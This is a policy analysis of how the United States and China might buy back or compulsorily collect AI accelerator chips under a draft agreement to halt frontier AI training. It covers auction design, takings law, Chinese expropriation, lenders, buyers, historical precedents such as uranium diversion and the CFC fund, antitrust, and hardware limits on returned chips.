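| Stage | Target | Stations wanted | Mobile companies offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
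| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Of the 2,194 stations eligible for the FCC's incentive auction, 1,029 took part and 175 sold. Most of the sellers went off the air, and 30 moved to less desirable frequencies. Benton's *The Incentive Auction "By the Numbers"* (2017) puts the largest payment to one station at $304 million and the surplus for reducing the federal deficit at $7.3 billion. The FCC then gave the remaining stations 39 months to change channels (FCC, 2017).

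The price rose steeply with the target. Clearing 108 MHz instead of 84 would have freed 29% more spectrum for four times the money. Part of the increase arose because the larger target ran into channel 37, which was reserved for radio astronomy, and the FCC would have had to clear extra channels around it. A chip buyer would not face that obstacle, but would still have to pay more and more to persuade the most reluctant owners to sell.

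In other ways, chips would be much easier to auction. One working H100 is about as good as another, so owners compete from the start, and the buyer does not need the kind of software that fitted the remaining broadcast stations into the available channels. The broadcast auction took 13 months (Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2023), and Congress authorised it four years before it began. Scher and colleagues' draft allows only 120 days for the whole collection. A chip auction could probably finish in a few weeks if officials had the rules and a list of qualified bidders ready.

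### A chip auction with four owners

Suppose four owners have 100 H100s each, and each will sell all of its chips or none. Owner A would accept $8,000 per chip, B $12,000, C $16,000 and D $22,000. The government wants 200 chips but does not know these figures.

The price starts at $30,000 per chip and falls. All four owners stay in until it reaches $22,000, when D leaves. The other three still have 300 chips, so the price keeps falling. At $16,000, C leaves too. The government now needs every chip that A and B have, so the auction stops and it pays them $16,000 per chip, or $3.2 million between them.

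A price list could have done as well only if officials had guessed the right price. At $10,000 they would have collected 100 chips, and at $17,500 they would have bought 300 for $5.25 million. In the auction, A and B do best by staying in until the price falls to what their chips are worth to them. If B left at $20,000 hoping for a better deal, it would give up a profit of $4,000 per chip. Milgrom and Segal show in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that this strategy is best in a class of such auctions, provided each bidder has only one thing to sell. The winners also never have to reveal the lowest price they would have taken.

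If the government wanted 300 chips, the auction would stop when D left, and the other three would each receive $22,000 per chip, for a total of $6.6 million. Buying 50% more chips would cost a little more than twice as much.

A bidder with several lots to sell can gain by withholding some of them. Suppose B and C belong to the same company and the target is 200 chips. If the company bids honestly, it sells B's chips at $16,000 each and makes a profit of $400,000. If it withdraws C's chips at the start, the price stops at $22,000, when D leaves. The company then makes $1 million on B's chips and still has C's. The government collects the same 200 chips but pays $4.4 million. Owner A also gains from the higher price.

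Doraszelski and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the broadcast auction, where many companies owned several stations. In simulations based on estimates of each station's value, withholding stations raised total payments by 13.5% at the final target and 42.4% at the first. These percentages are rough because the simulations substantially underpredicted actual payments, but the researchers think the true effect was larger. They also note that private equity firms had bought stations before the auction, sold 40% of them in it and disposed of another 54% soon afterwards, mostly at a loss. A rule that stopped owners from withholding only the stations unlikely to earn much would have removed 71–89% of the increase. A chip buyer could use a similar rule, or announce that it would buy fewer chips if the price stayed high, which would make withholding riskier.

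Withholding becomes far more profitable when the buyer cannot reach its target without one owner's chips. Suppose A, B and C have 50 chips each and D has 250, and the government wants 300 of the 400. The three smaller owners have only 150 in total, so the government needs D's chips from the first round. In the broadcast auction, D's price would stop falling immediately, at $30,000. The other owners would compete to supply the last 50 chips, and A would win at $12,000.

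D would receive $7.5 million for chips it values at $5.5 million. If the opening price had been $40,000, D would have received $10 million. The government therefore learns nothing from the auction about what D would accept. A low opening price limits the overpayment, but D might refuse it, and then the programme would miss its target. If the target were 100 chips, the government would not need D's chips and would buy from A and B for $16,000 per chip.

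The real market looks more like this second example. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so no buyer could collect more than 29% without buying from at least one of them. A buyer seeking more than about 75% would have to buy from Google. An auction suits a programme to buy some of the chips held by small and medium-sized owners. To acquire nearly all chips, the government would have to negotiate with the largest owners, regulate them or compel them to sell.

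### Compulsory purchase in the United States

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might gather chips through the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Owners cannot refuse to sell but can challenge the price in court. Congress would probably have to pass a new law first. The president's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act of 1950 lapsed in 1953.

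Courts usually set just compensation at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. This prevents D from demanding $40,000, but it can leave an owner worse off than a voluntary sale would. In Mitchell v. United States (1925), the army took farmland from a family that grew a special kind of corn for canning. The family received the value of the land but nothing for the loss of its business. A company that lost its chips might get nothing for lost profits or an empty data centre, unless it could persuade a court that the chips and the building formed a single property. Congress could pay more, as Australia did in its gun buy-back by compensating dealers for lost business. By the end, 480 dealers had filed claims.

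### Seizing chips and restricting their use

The government owes much more when it takes chips than when it limits what owners may do with them. The leading case on seizure is Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015). To support raisin prices, a federal programme required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year, and the Horne family refused. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects movable property as well as land, and that the requirement was a taking even though growers kept a right to share in any profit when the government sold the raisins. A law that forced owners to hand over their H100s would therefore probably require full payment, even if it promised them a share of any later rent from the chips.

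The Court added that a limit on raisin production might have cost the Hornes just as much without being a taking of this kind. In Andrus v. Allard (1979), traders challenged a ban by Congress on selling eagle feathers, including those in old artefacts they had acquired legally. The traders lost the most profitable use of their property, but the Court found no taking because they could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them.

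A ban on large training runs looks more like Andrus than Horne, because the owner keeps the chips and can still earn money from inference. Courts would probably weigh the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the nature of the rule, as the Supreme Court did in Penn Central v. New York City (1978). If the ban cut the price of an H100 from $22,700 to $7,100, the owner would lose 69% of its value, but the Supreme Court has upheld land-use restrictions that cost owners 75% or more.

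Forced relocation is harder to classify, because owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. An owner could reply that a government that decides where the chips sit and who can touch them has effectively taken possession. Owners could also challenge permanent inspections as a taking. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms, but it said that ordinary safety inspections would usually be allowed.

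Recent cases about bump stocks show how uncertain the law is when the government orders people to give up or destroy something it considers dangerous. A bump stock lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In December 2018, a federal rule classed bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without payment. The owners who sued in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. USA*, in the Court of Federal Claims, had destroyed 74,995 of them.

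That court dismissed the claims in 2019, holding that the government need not pay when it uses its "police power" to protect public safety. In McCutchen v. United States (2021), the Federal Circuit reached the same result for another reason. It reasoned that federal law had long banned machine guns, so buyers had never acquired a full right to keep devices that a valid rule might class as machine guns. Judge Wallach disagreed with this reasoning and would have relied on the police power instead, according to the Fed Circuit Blog (2021).

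In 2024, the Supreme Court struck down the rule because bump stocks are not machine guns. The owners revived their suit, and the Court of Federal Claims (2025) ruled in May 2025 that they had a valid claim of a physical taking. In June 2026, the court again accepted in the same case that an order to destroy the devices could be a taking, according to the legal blog Inverse Condemnation (2026).

The government could not easily use the McCutchen argument for chips that people already own, because no law restricted those chips when their owners bought them. The argument would be stronger for chips bought after Congress passed a law allowing the government to collect them. This is a reason to pass such a law early, even if the programme would start much later. The government could make the police-power argument for all chips, because the programme's purpose would be to prevent a catastrophe.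 That argument's weakness is Horne, which treats physical seizure as a taking even when the government has a good reason for it.

### Value that the government creates

A compulsory purchase programme would also have to deal with the price changes it causes. American courts generally do not make the government pay for demand it created. In United States v. Miller (1943), landowners near a federal dam project could not claim the rise in land prices the project had caused. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a tugboat in United States v. Cors (1949). Tugs had become scarce and expensive in wartime partly because the government was requisitioning them, and the Court excluded that part of the increase from the owner's compensation.

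These cases suggest that the owner of an H100 could not claim compensation for a price increase caused by an approaching buy-back. They probably also rule out compensation for the $25,000 that a halt in chip production would add to the value of an H100, at least if the halt and the purchase belonged to the same programme. A court might decide differently if the halt came years earlier under a separate law, because people would by then have traded chips at the higher price.

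Losses caused by the programme are more contentious. For land, a 1970 federal statute directs agencies to ignore any fall in value that their own project has caused. If courts applied the same principle to chips, the government could not ban training, wait for prices to fall, and then seize the chips at the lower price. But the government could cite United States v. Commodities Trading Corp. (1950), which arose after the army requisitioned a company's black pepper during the Second World War. The Supreme Court set compensation at the legal price ceiling, although the company could have kept the pepper until controls ended and sold it for more. The outcome for chips may depend on whether judges see the training ban as a safety law that applies generally, as the price controls did, or as the first step of the purchase.

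A loss of $15,600 per chip across 40 million H100-equivalents comes to $624 billion. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by specifying a valuation date and method in the law, though owners could still argue in court that the resulting payment was too low.

### Expropriation in China

The draft agreement would also bind China, where the law gives owners less control over the price. Since 2004 the Chinese constitution has allowed the state to expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest, provided it follows the law and pays compensation. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, calls for "fair and reasonable" compensation but does not define this as market value.

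The Code's detailed rules on permanent expropriation concern land and buildings. For movable property such as chips, it provides mainly for temporary requisition in emergencies, after which the state must return the property. Under the Legislation Law, only national legislation can authorise the expropriation of property that the state does not own. A permanent collection of chips from private companies would therefore probably need a new law. Passing one would be much easier in China than in the United States.

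Owners could sue an agency over the compensation it offered, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a national law because the compensation it provides is too low. The government has also imposed large losses through regulation alone. In 2021 it ordered companies that tutored children in core school subjects to become non-profit organisations, without setting up a general scheme to compensate their shareholders.

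The same treaty could thus cost the two governments very different amounts per chip. American companies might object if their Chinese competitors had to give up hardware for less, but a bigger worry is that low compensation would encourage Chinese owners to hide chips. Either government therefore has a reason to pay owners well, even if it can compel them to sell.

### Lenders and lessees

Someone other than the owner may have a claim to a chip. Companies have borrowed heavily against accelerators, and the lender can usually seize the chips if the borrower stops paying. In the United States, this right normally survives a sale unless the lender agrees to give it up, and it extends to the money the borrower receives. A buyer who doesn't check for such claims could pay the owner in full and then face a demand from the lender.

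When buying other equipment that may be security for a loan, buyers normally search the public register of secured loans, ask the lender how much the borrower still owes, pay the lender first and get a written release. The owner receives whatever is left of the price.

Often the owner will have nothing left after repaying the lender. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s and still owes $20 million on them. At $17,500 per chip, the government pays $17.5 million, all of which goes to the lender, and the company is left with no chips and a debt of $2.5 million. It would not accept this offer voluntarily. The lender might forgive the remaining debt if it expected a training ban to make the chips worth even less, so in a voluntary programme the government would sometimes have to negotiate with lenders before owners.

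The government cannot avoid lenders' claims by making a purchase compulsory. In Armstrong v. United States (1960), a shipbuilder had failed to finish some navy boats, and the government took over the hulls. Unpaid suppliers of materials had a legal claim on the hulls but could not enforce it against the government. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the suppliers' property and owed them compensation. In a compulsory purchase of chips, a court would normally divide the award between the owner and the lender.

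Lessees may also have a share in the award. Suppose a company leases an identified set of H100s for two more years at $2 an hour, and the market rent is $2.95 in the first year and about $2.07 in the second. The lease saves the company about $8,900 per chip over the two years, if it pays for every hour. American courts have awarded tenants this kind of saving when the government took the buildings they rented. If a court valued the chip at $22,700 and treated the lease the same way, the owner would receive only about $13,800, before any payment to a lender.

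Most customers of cloud companies are in a weaker position, because they have bought computing time and have no right to any particular chip. The closest precedent is Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused to compensate Omnia because the government had taken the steel and not the contract, which it had only prevented from being carried out. A start-up that had reserved a year of cheap computing time could lose it in the same way. It would have to seek a refund from the cloud company, whose contract may excuse it from delivering when a government order makes delivery impossible.

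## Who would buy the chips and who would pay

In any programme, someone has to pay the chips' owners and lenders, take delivery, and decide who may use the chips afterwards. The buyer could be a national agency, an international body or a consortium of companies. Whoever controls the use of the chips holds a great deal of power, because a million H100s running at half of peak speed could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about a week.

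### Three possible buyers

| | National agency | International body | Company consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Can compel owners to sell, inspect sites and prosecute | Only those its members grant | Can only make contracts |
| Money | Taxes, borrowing, rents | Members' contributions, rents | Members' fees, rents |
| Who holds the chips | The agency or a contractor | The body, on some member's territory | The members or a company they own jointly |
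| Main check on misuse | Legislature, courts, foreign inspectors | Members' votes and vetoes | Antitrust law, government supervision |

A national agency would be the easiest buyer to set up. But governments want computing power too, as the $9 billion approved for US spy agencies' chips suggests, and an agency with a large stock might lend it to the military. Scher and colleagues' draft would bar everyone, including governments, from starting a training run above 10²² FLOP without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A legislature could also bar the agency from operating chips itself, so that it had to destroy them or pass them to a separate body.

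An international body would depend on national police and courts to collect the chips, and would have to store them in a country whose government could seize them. A small precedent is the reserve of reactor-grade uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has owned in Kazakhstan since 2019. Donors gave about $150 million for the reserve.

The draft's governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, which would have to agree on the budget and every new policy. Neither could take the chips for itself, but a dispute could leave the chips idle, and the two could agree on uses that benefited them both but harmed other countries. Critics of the AI Futures Project's Plan A raise similar problems. One complains that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the two countries start disabling each other's data centres.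 Another argues that whoever carries out such a plan would always gain by switching to a version that gave them more power. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better structure.

A consortium would have money, buildings and staff who know how to run the chips. It would also have the clearest conflict of interest, because its members would gain whenever they retired a rival's chip. The United States had to manage a similar conflict when it used a company to buy uranium from Russian warheads.

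### Megatons to Megawatts

Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235 and reactor fuel is 4–5%, so diluting weapons uranium turns it into reactor fuel. In February 1993, the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of weapons uranium from Russia over 20 years. Russia diluted the uranium and shipped it to USEC, an American fuel supplier that the US government owned at the time. USEC used it to supply power companies under its existing contracts, and paid Russia about $450 million a year. American electricity customers therefore covered most of the cost. By the early 2000s, the uranium made up about 45% of US reactor fuel and generated a tenth of the country's electricity. *Energy from Bombs* (Timbie, 2004), written by a State Department adviser, is the main source for this history.

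Each government could check the other. American experts visited the Russian plants, and Russian monitors visited the American companies that received the fuel. Instruments on the pipes at two of the Russian sites continuously measured the dilution. The programme reached its full 500 tonnes in 2013, but it nearly broke down several times over money.

The first dispute was about trade. Raw uranium accounted for a third of the fuel's value and enrichment for the rest. American producers had already won restrictions on cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, so Russia received money for the enrichment but could not sell the raw uranium. It interrupted deliveries in response. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that deliveries were about 19 tonnes behind schedule by the end of 1999. The governments settled the dispute that year, after Congress provided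 $325 million to buy two years' worth of the unsold uranium. The US Department of Energy also agreed to keep 22,000 tonnes off the market for ten years.

The second dispute was about price. A five-year contract raised Russia's price to about $90 per unit of enrichment work by 2001, while market prices fell. USEC, which the government had privatised in 1998, asked for compensation for its losses. Officials started interviewing possible replacements, and USEC dropped the request. In 2002 USEC and Russia tied the price to a three-year average of market prices, which NEI Magazine expected to lower it by around $20.

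A government buying chips could copy both solutions by tying the price to a long average and, if a company ran the programme, keeping the right to replace that company at short notice.

### Whether rents could pay for the chips

The buyer can also earn money from recovered chips by renting them out for inference. The next table compares the rents with a purchase price of $17,500. It uses the earlier valuation of an H100 after a training ban, with a 15% discount rate.

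| Assumption | Value of future rents | Share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| Rents fall 30% a year, three years left | $7,100 | 41% |
| Production halt keeps rents level, five years left | $17,400 | 99% |
| Same, but the chip earns only 42% of the income | $7,300 | 42% |

The second row, which looks as good as the uranium agreement, leaves out the cost of buildings, networks and servers. The third row accounts for these by using the 42% share estimated earlier for a B200. A government could borrow at a lower rate than a company, and at 4% interest it would recover about 56% of the price in the third row. Rents could therefore cover roughly half the cost of the chips if production stopped, and less if it continued.

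Once Russia had diluted its uranium and a reactor had burned it, nobody could put it back in a warhead, whereas an H100 can still train models after five years of running trained models for customers. Income from renting out chips might even make a government reluctant to destroy them or to lower the limit on their use.

Private cloud companies might object to a public competitor, much as American miners objected to Russian uranium. Congress eased the miners' problem with a quota that let in Russia's raw uranium gradually, from about 4% of the US market in 1998 to 37% in 2009. A public buyer of chips could limit its rentals in a similar way, but would then recover less of what it spent.

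### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries wanted help with the cost, so in 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries contribute in proportion to their shares of the United Nations budget. The Fund pays for "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty after subtracting any savings.

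Seven richer and seven developing countries sit on the Fund's executive committee. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can spend the money alone. An international chip buyer could use a similar rule once it had more than two members, which would partly answer the critics of Plan A.

Before the committee set a payment for closing CFC factories, independent engineers audited each factory's capacity, output and costs. The committee used the audits to estimate the profits owners would lose by closing early, allowed for dismantling and payments to workers, and then negotiated a total with the government. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to end the production of about 45,000 tonnes of CFCs a year by 2010, or roughly $3,300 per tonne of yearly output. India received $82 million for about 22,600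 tonnes, or roughly $3,600 per tonne.

The Fund paid in annual instalments. Each year the country had to keep production below a falling limit, and auditors working with the World Bank checked this by comparing factory records with sales, stocks and purchases of raw materials. When a production line closed, its owner had to dismantle it and destroy the main equipment. China stopped nearly all production in mid-2007, two and a half years early.

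Instalments would suit payments to governments in a chip programme, because an international body could hold back part of each payment until inspectors had confirmed the latest chip count. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund refused to pay for converting equipment that companies had installed after 25 July 1995, a rule similar to the cutoff date proposed for chips.

Checks at known factories did not stop people from making CFCs elsewhere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions fell again after the discovery. A hidden data centre would be harder to find because it gives off no similar gas that stations in other countries could detect.

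The sums are also much larger for chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft treaty, Scher (2025) compared a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's share value of $4 trillion. Nvidia's data-centre sales are a fairer comparison, because the CFC figure measures sales rather than company value. At the mid-2026 rate of about $356 billion a year, they are still some 35 times the CFC market. The Fund has collected roughly $5 billion since 1991, less than 1% of what all the world's accelerators would cost at the resale price.

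### Dividing the bill between countries

Companies based in the United States own most of the world's AI chips, so how an agreement defines equal sacrifice matters a lot. If a country has N chips priced at p each, a percentage cut of c costs p × c × N, and a limit of L chips costs p × (N − L).

Suppose country A has 30 million H100-equivalents and country B has 3 million, figures loosely based on the United States and China. They agree to remove 90% of their combined stock, at $17,500 per H100-equivalent.

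| | Equal percentage cuts | Equal remaining totals |
|---|---|---|
| A gives up | 27 million | 28.35 million |
| B gives up | 2.7 million | 1.35 million |
| A keeps | 3 million | 1.65 million |
| B keeps | 300,000 | 1.65 million |
| Cost of A's chips | $473 billion | $496 billion |
| Cost of B's chips | $47 billion | $24 billion |

Compared with percentage cuts, equal totals raise A's bill by 5% and halve B's. They change the balance of power much more, because A keeps ten times as many chips as B under percentage cuts but loses its lead under equal totals. With a smaller overall reduction, B might not have to give up any chips. For example, if each could keep 3 million, A would pay $473 billion and B would pay nothing.

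Arms control treaties have set both equal and unequal limits. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 nuclear warheads each, which was easier to accept because their stocks were similar. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio of five to three between American and Japanese battleships. Both governments might sign a chip agreement only if its ratio were somewhere between ten to one and one to one.

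Each country could pay for its own chips, and American taxpayers would then mostly be paying American companies. Sharing the total by ability to pay would send far more money abroad. The United States pays 22% of the United Nations budget and China pays about 20%. If A and B split their $520 billion in the same proportion, B would pay about $248 billion. That is $200 billion more than its own chips would cost under percentage cuts, and the extra money would go to companies in A, which no Chinese government is likely to accept.

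A shared fund makes more sense for countries with few chips and little money. Scher and colleagues' draft would finance its regular budget from contributions by the council's members, though it does not mention using that budget to buy chips. Buying a million H100-equivalents in poorer countries would cost $17.5 billion. The uranium agreement included a similar payment. Ukraine wanted compensation for giving up 1,900 strategic warheads, so the United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel. Russia repaid the advance in uranium.

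### Why companies cannot easily do it themselves

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If rival cloud companies agreed what to pay for used chips and then took them out of service, they would be fixing a price and reducing the supply of computing. The agreement would look worse if they then charged more to rent out the chips they kept.

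A lawsuit in September 2026 suggests that it takes little to attract an antitrust claim. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

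According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers who are suing accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements, which may not be enough to win the case. A chip consortium would leave more evidence in its signed contracts, budget and list of retired chips. A successful antitrust claim can bring three times the actual damages.

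Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work need not wait for one. Senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The Trump administration was hostile and said the companies wanted protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also called the request a ruse.

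Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider this defence.

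That case is a serious obstacle for a private buy-back, whose only purpose would be safety. Guidance might cover joint research or the exchange of safety information. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for such work than the debate suggests. But guidance would probably not cover an agreement to shrink the market.

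It would be safer for companies to provide the money and a government agency to make the decisions. Congress could impose a levy on large data centres, and the agency would choose which chips to buy and set the prices. The US government used a similar arrangement in 2003, when it bought out 91 West Coast fishing trawlers for $46 million and the remaining fishermen agreed to repay most of the money through a fee on their catch. They expected to earn more with fewer competitors, and owners of the remaining chips might expect the same.

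### Paying the companies that created the risk

If the five largest American owners still hold 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, they would receive about $500 billion of the $700 billion needed to buy it all at the resale price. Many people would object to giving public money to the companies whose race to build more powerful AI made the programme necessary. The companies could also hardly say they didn't know the risks. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and Altman's description of superintelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Investors would also learn from full payment that they keep the profits from a dangerous technology while taxpayers cover the losses.

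The main argument for paying chip owners is that they would comply faster and cooperate more. Bump-stock owners were still in court more than seven years after the government ordered them to destroy their devices, and chip owners would have far more money for lawyers. A government could pay only owners who gave up their right to sue, opened their records and helped inspectors trace any chips they had sold. If the danger is as great as supporters of a buy-back believe, saving even a few months could be worth a large payment.

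This reply is strongest for small owners, who can hide their chips and mostly had no part in the race. It is weaker for the five large companies, because the government could restrict their training without buying anything. They could still delay the restrictions in court, which would justify paying them something to settle quickly, but not necessarily the full value of their chips.

The United States treated its own CFC producers less generously than the Multilateral Fund treated those in China and India. It gave the American companies shrinking production allowances and did not buy their factories. The limits made CFCs scarcer and more expensive, so Congress also taxed them from 1990, partly to take back the extra profit. A chip programme could buy the chips it had to remove and similarly tax the higher rents that large companies earned on those they kept.

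## What owners would receive in exchange

Money is of little use to an owner who needs computing power and cannot buy it elsewhere, which could easily happen during a shortage or a halt in production. A trade-in could instead give the university laboratory new chips that can run models but not train them, its own H100s back with restrictions, access to chips in a monitored facility, or credits for computing services. These options differ in how soon a government could supply them and how well they would prevent large training runs.

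### New inference-only chips

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and they spend much of that time waiting for data. Designers of inference chips therefore favour fast, plentiful memory over extra arithmetic speed and very large chip networks. Google's latest TPUs come in a training version and an inference version. The table uses chip figures from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) and group sizes from StorageReview and NAND Research.

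| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4 bits, FLOP per second | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 6.5 TB per second | 8.6 TB per second |
| Memory on the processor itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in the largest linked group | 9,600 | 1,152 |

Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* explains that the company sized the 8i's on-chip memory to hold the data a model keeps about a conversation in progress.

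The 8i is better at inference, but it still has 80% of the 8t's arithmetic speed. Suppose it runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, and achieves half of its 8-bit peak in practice. A full group of 1,152 chips would then pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft agreement's limit for new models, in about four days. A trade-in that allowed any chip sold for inference as a replacement would therefore do little to prevent training.

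Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU is more specialised. It has only 500 MB of memory, all on the processor, and no high-bandwidth memory. According to Nvidia, it reads that memory at 150 TB per second. That is about 45 times as fast as an H100 reads its memory. A rack of 256 LPUs holds 128 GB, enough to run a fairly large model. But training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, so the rack could train a model with only 8 billion parameters. Training one with 70 billion would take nine racks.

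Nine racks would be fast but awkward to train on. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference* reports 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, which would make the nine racks about as fast as 1,400 H100s. Someone would have to write training software for chips whose every step a compiler plans in advance (StorageReview, 2026). That would take skill and time, but nothing in the published design rules it out. Nvidia also pairs these racks with ordinary GPUs, which process the user's prompt while the LPUs generate the answer, so an owner who received the full system would get training-capable chips in exchange.

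Removing all but 4-bit arithmetic would hinder training more, though perhaps not for long. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. The surest way to prevent training is to build a finished model into the chip's circuits, as the Canadian start-up Taalas has done with a small version of Meta's Llama. Such a chip cannot train a different model, and its owner can run only the built-in model for the life of the chip. This matters less if a treaty has stopped anyone from developing better models.

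Owners of inference-only chips would give up more than large training runs. A laboratory with these chips could no longer adjust models for its own research, and might have to rewrite programs that it wrote for Nvidia's chips. It might also have to wait years for the chips, because new ones usually take that long to design and manufacture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that engineers usually cannot fix security flaws in hardware after manufacture, so one flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

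### The owner's own chips, with restrictions

A government could return the H100s much sooner if it could stop them from being used for large training runs. The simplest restriction is on the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart explain that efficient inference needs groups of dozens to the low hundreds of closely linked chips. They think governments could implement working limits on the links between such groups in less than a year.

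*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic about link limits built into chips, which it rates as speculative, but it rates limits on outside equipment as feasible in the near term. The two assessments are compatible. Technicians can remove switches and cables from a data centre fairly quickly, but inspectors then have to make sure that nobody puts them back.

One proposal would limit communication outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 GB per second. That would badly slow ordinary training of a large model, but methods like DiLoCo could still work. A group of 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within four months with no outside link. Bandwidth limits would therefore be more useful against frontier runs than against runs just above the draft's ban.

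Another option is to change the firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. An H100 already checks that its firmware has a valid signature before starting. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares the security features he wants in AI chips to those in modern phones. Nvidia could sign a version that limited a chip's speed or its links to other chips, and governments could require owners to install it. This would be quick, but older versions would have to stop working, and the limit would have to withstand determined attacks.

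Nvidia tried something similar in February 2021, launching a gaming card that slowed down when it detected software for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver without the limit, and by May 2022 miners could remove the limit completely. A developer with thousands of H100s would have far more money to spend on breaking a limit than those miners did.

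Usage licences would limit how much computing a chip could do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a chip with an allowance of FLOP that shuts down or slows sharply once it has used them up. The owner has to ask a regulator for more. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have proposed a version in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal speed when the licence expires. H100s already have counters that could track the total, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controlled the firmware might falsify their readings.

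A licence that only counts FLOP also does not distinguish training from inference. If the laboratory's 64 H100s ran inference at 10% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would use about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP a month. An allowance large enough for that would also cover a training run above 10²² FLOP, which requires approval under the draft. Three months' allowance would almost reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of an existing model.

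Chips could instead run only approved programs. Scher and Thiergart give the example of code that runs one version of Llama on one type of server. This would block training directly, but they expect it to require new hardware. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing a chip by reducing the size or speed of parts of its memory. They aim to limit AI performance in general, so the owner would probably lose inference speed too.

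### How soon restrictions could be ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about existing chips. They think technicians could retrofit these in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were, and that weaker controls might be ready within months. Even so, most owners would need another arrangement when the draft's 120-day deadline for gathering chips expired.

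Progress in 2026 has mostly been on tracking chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which checks the identity and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

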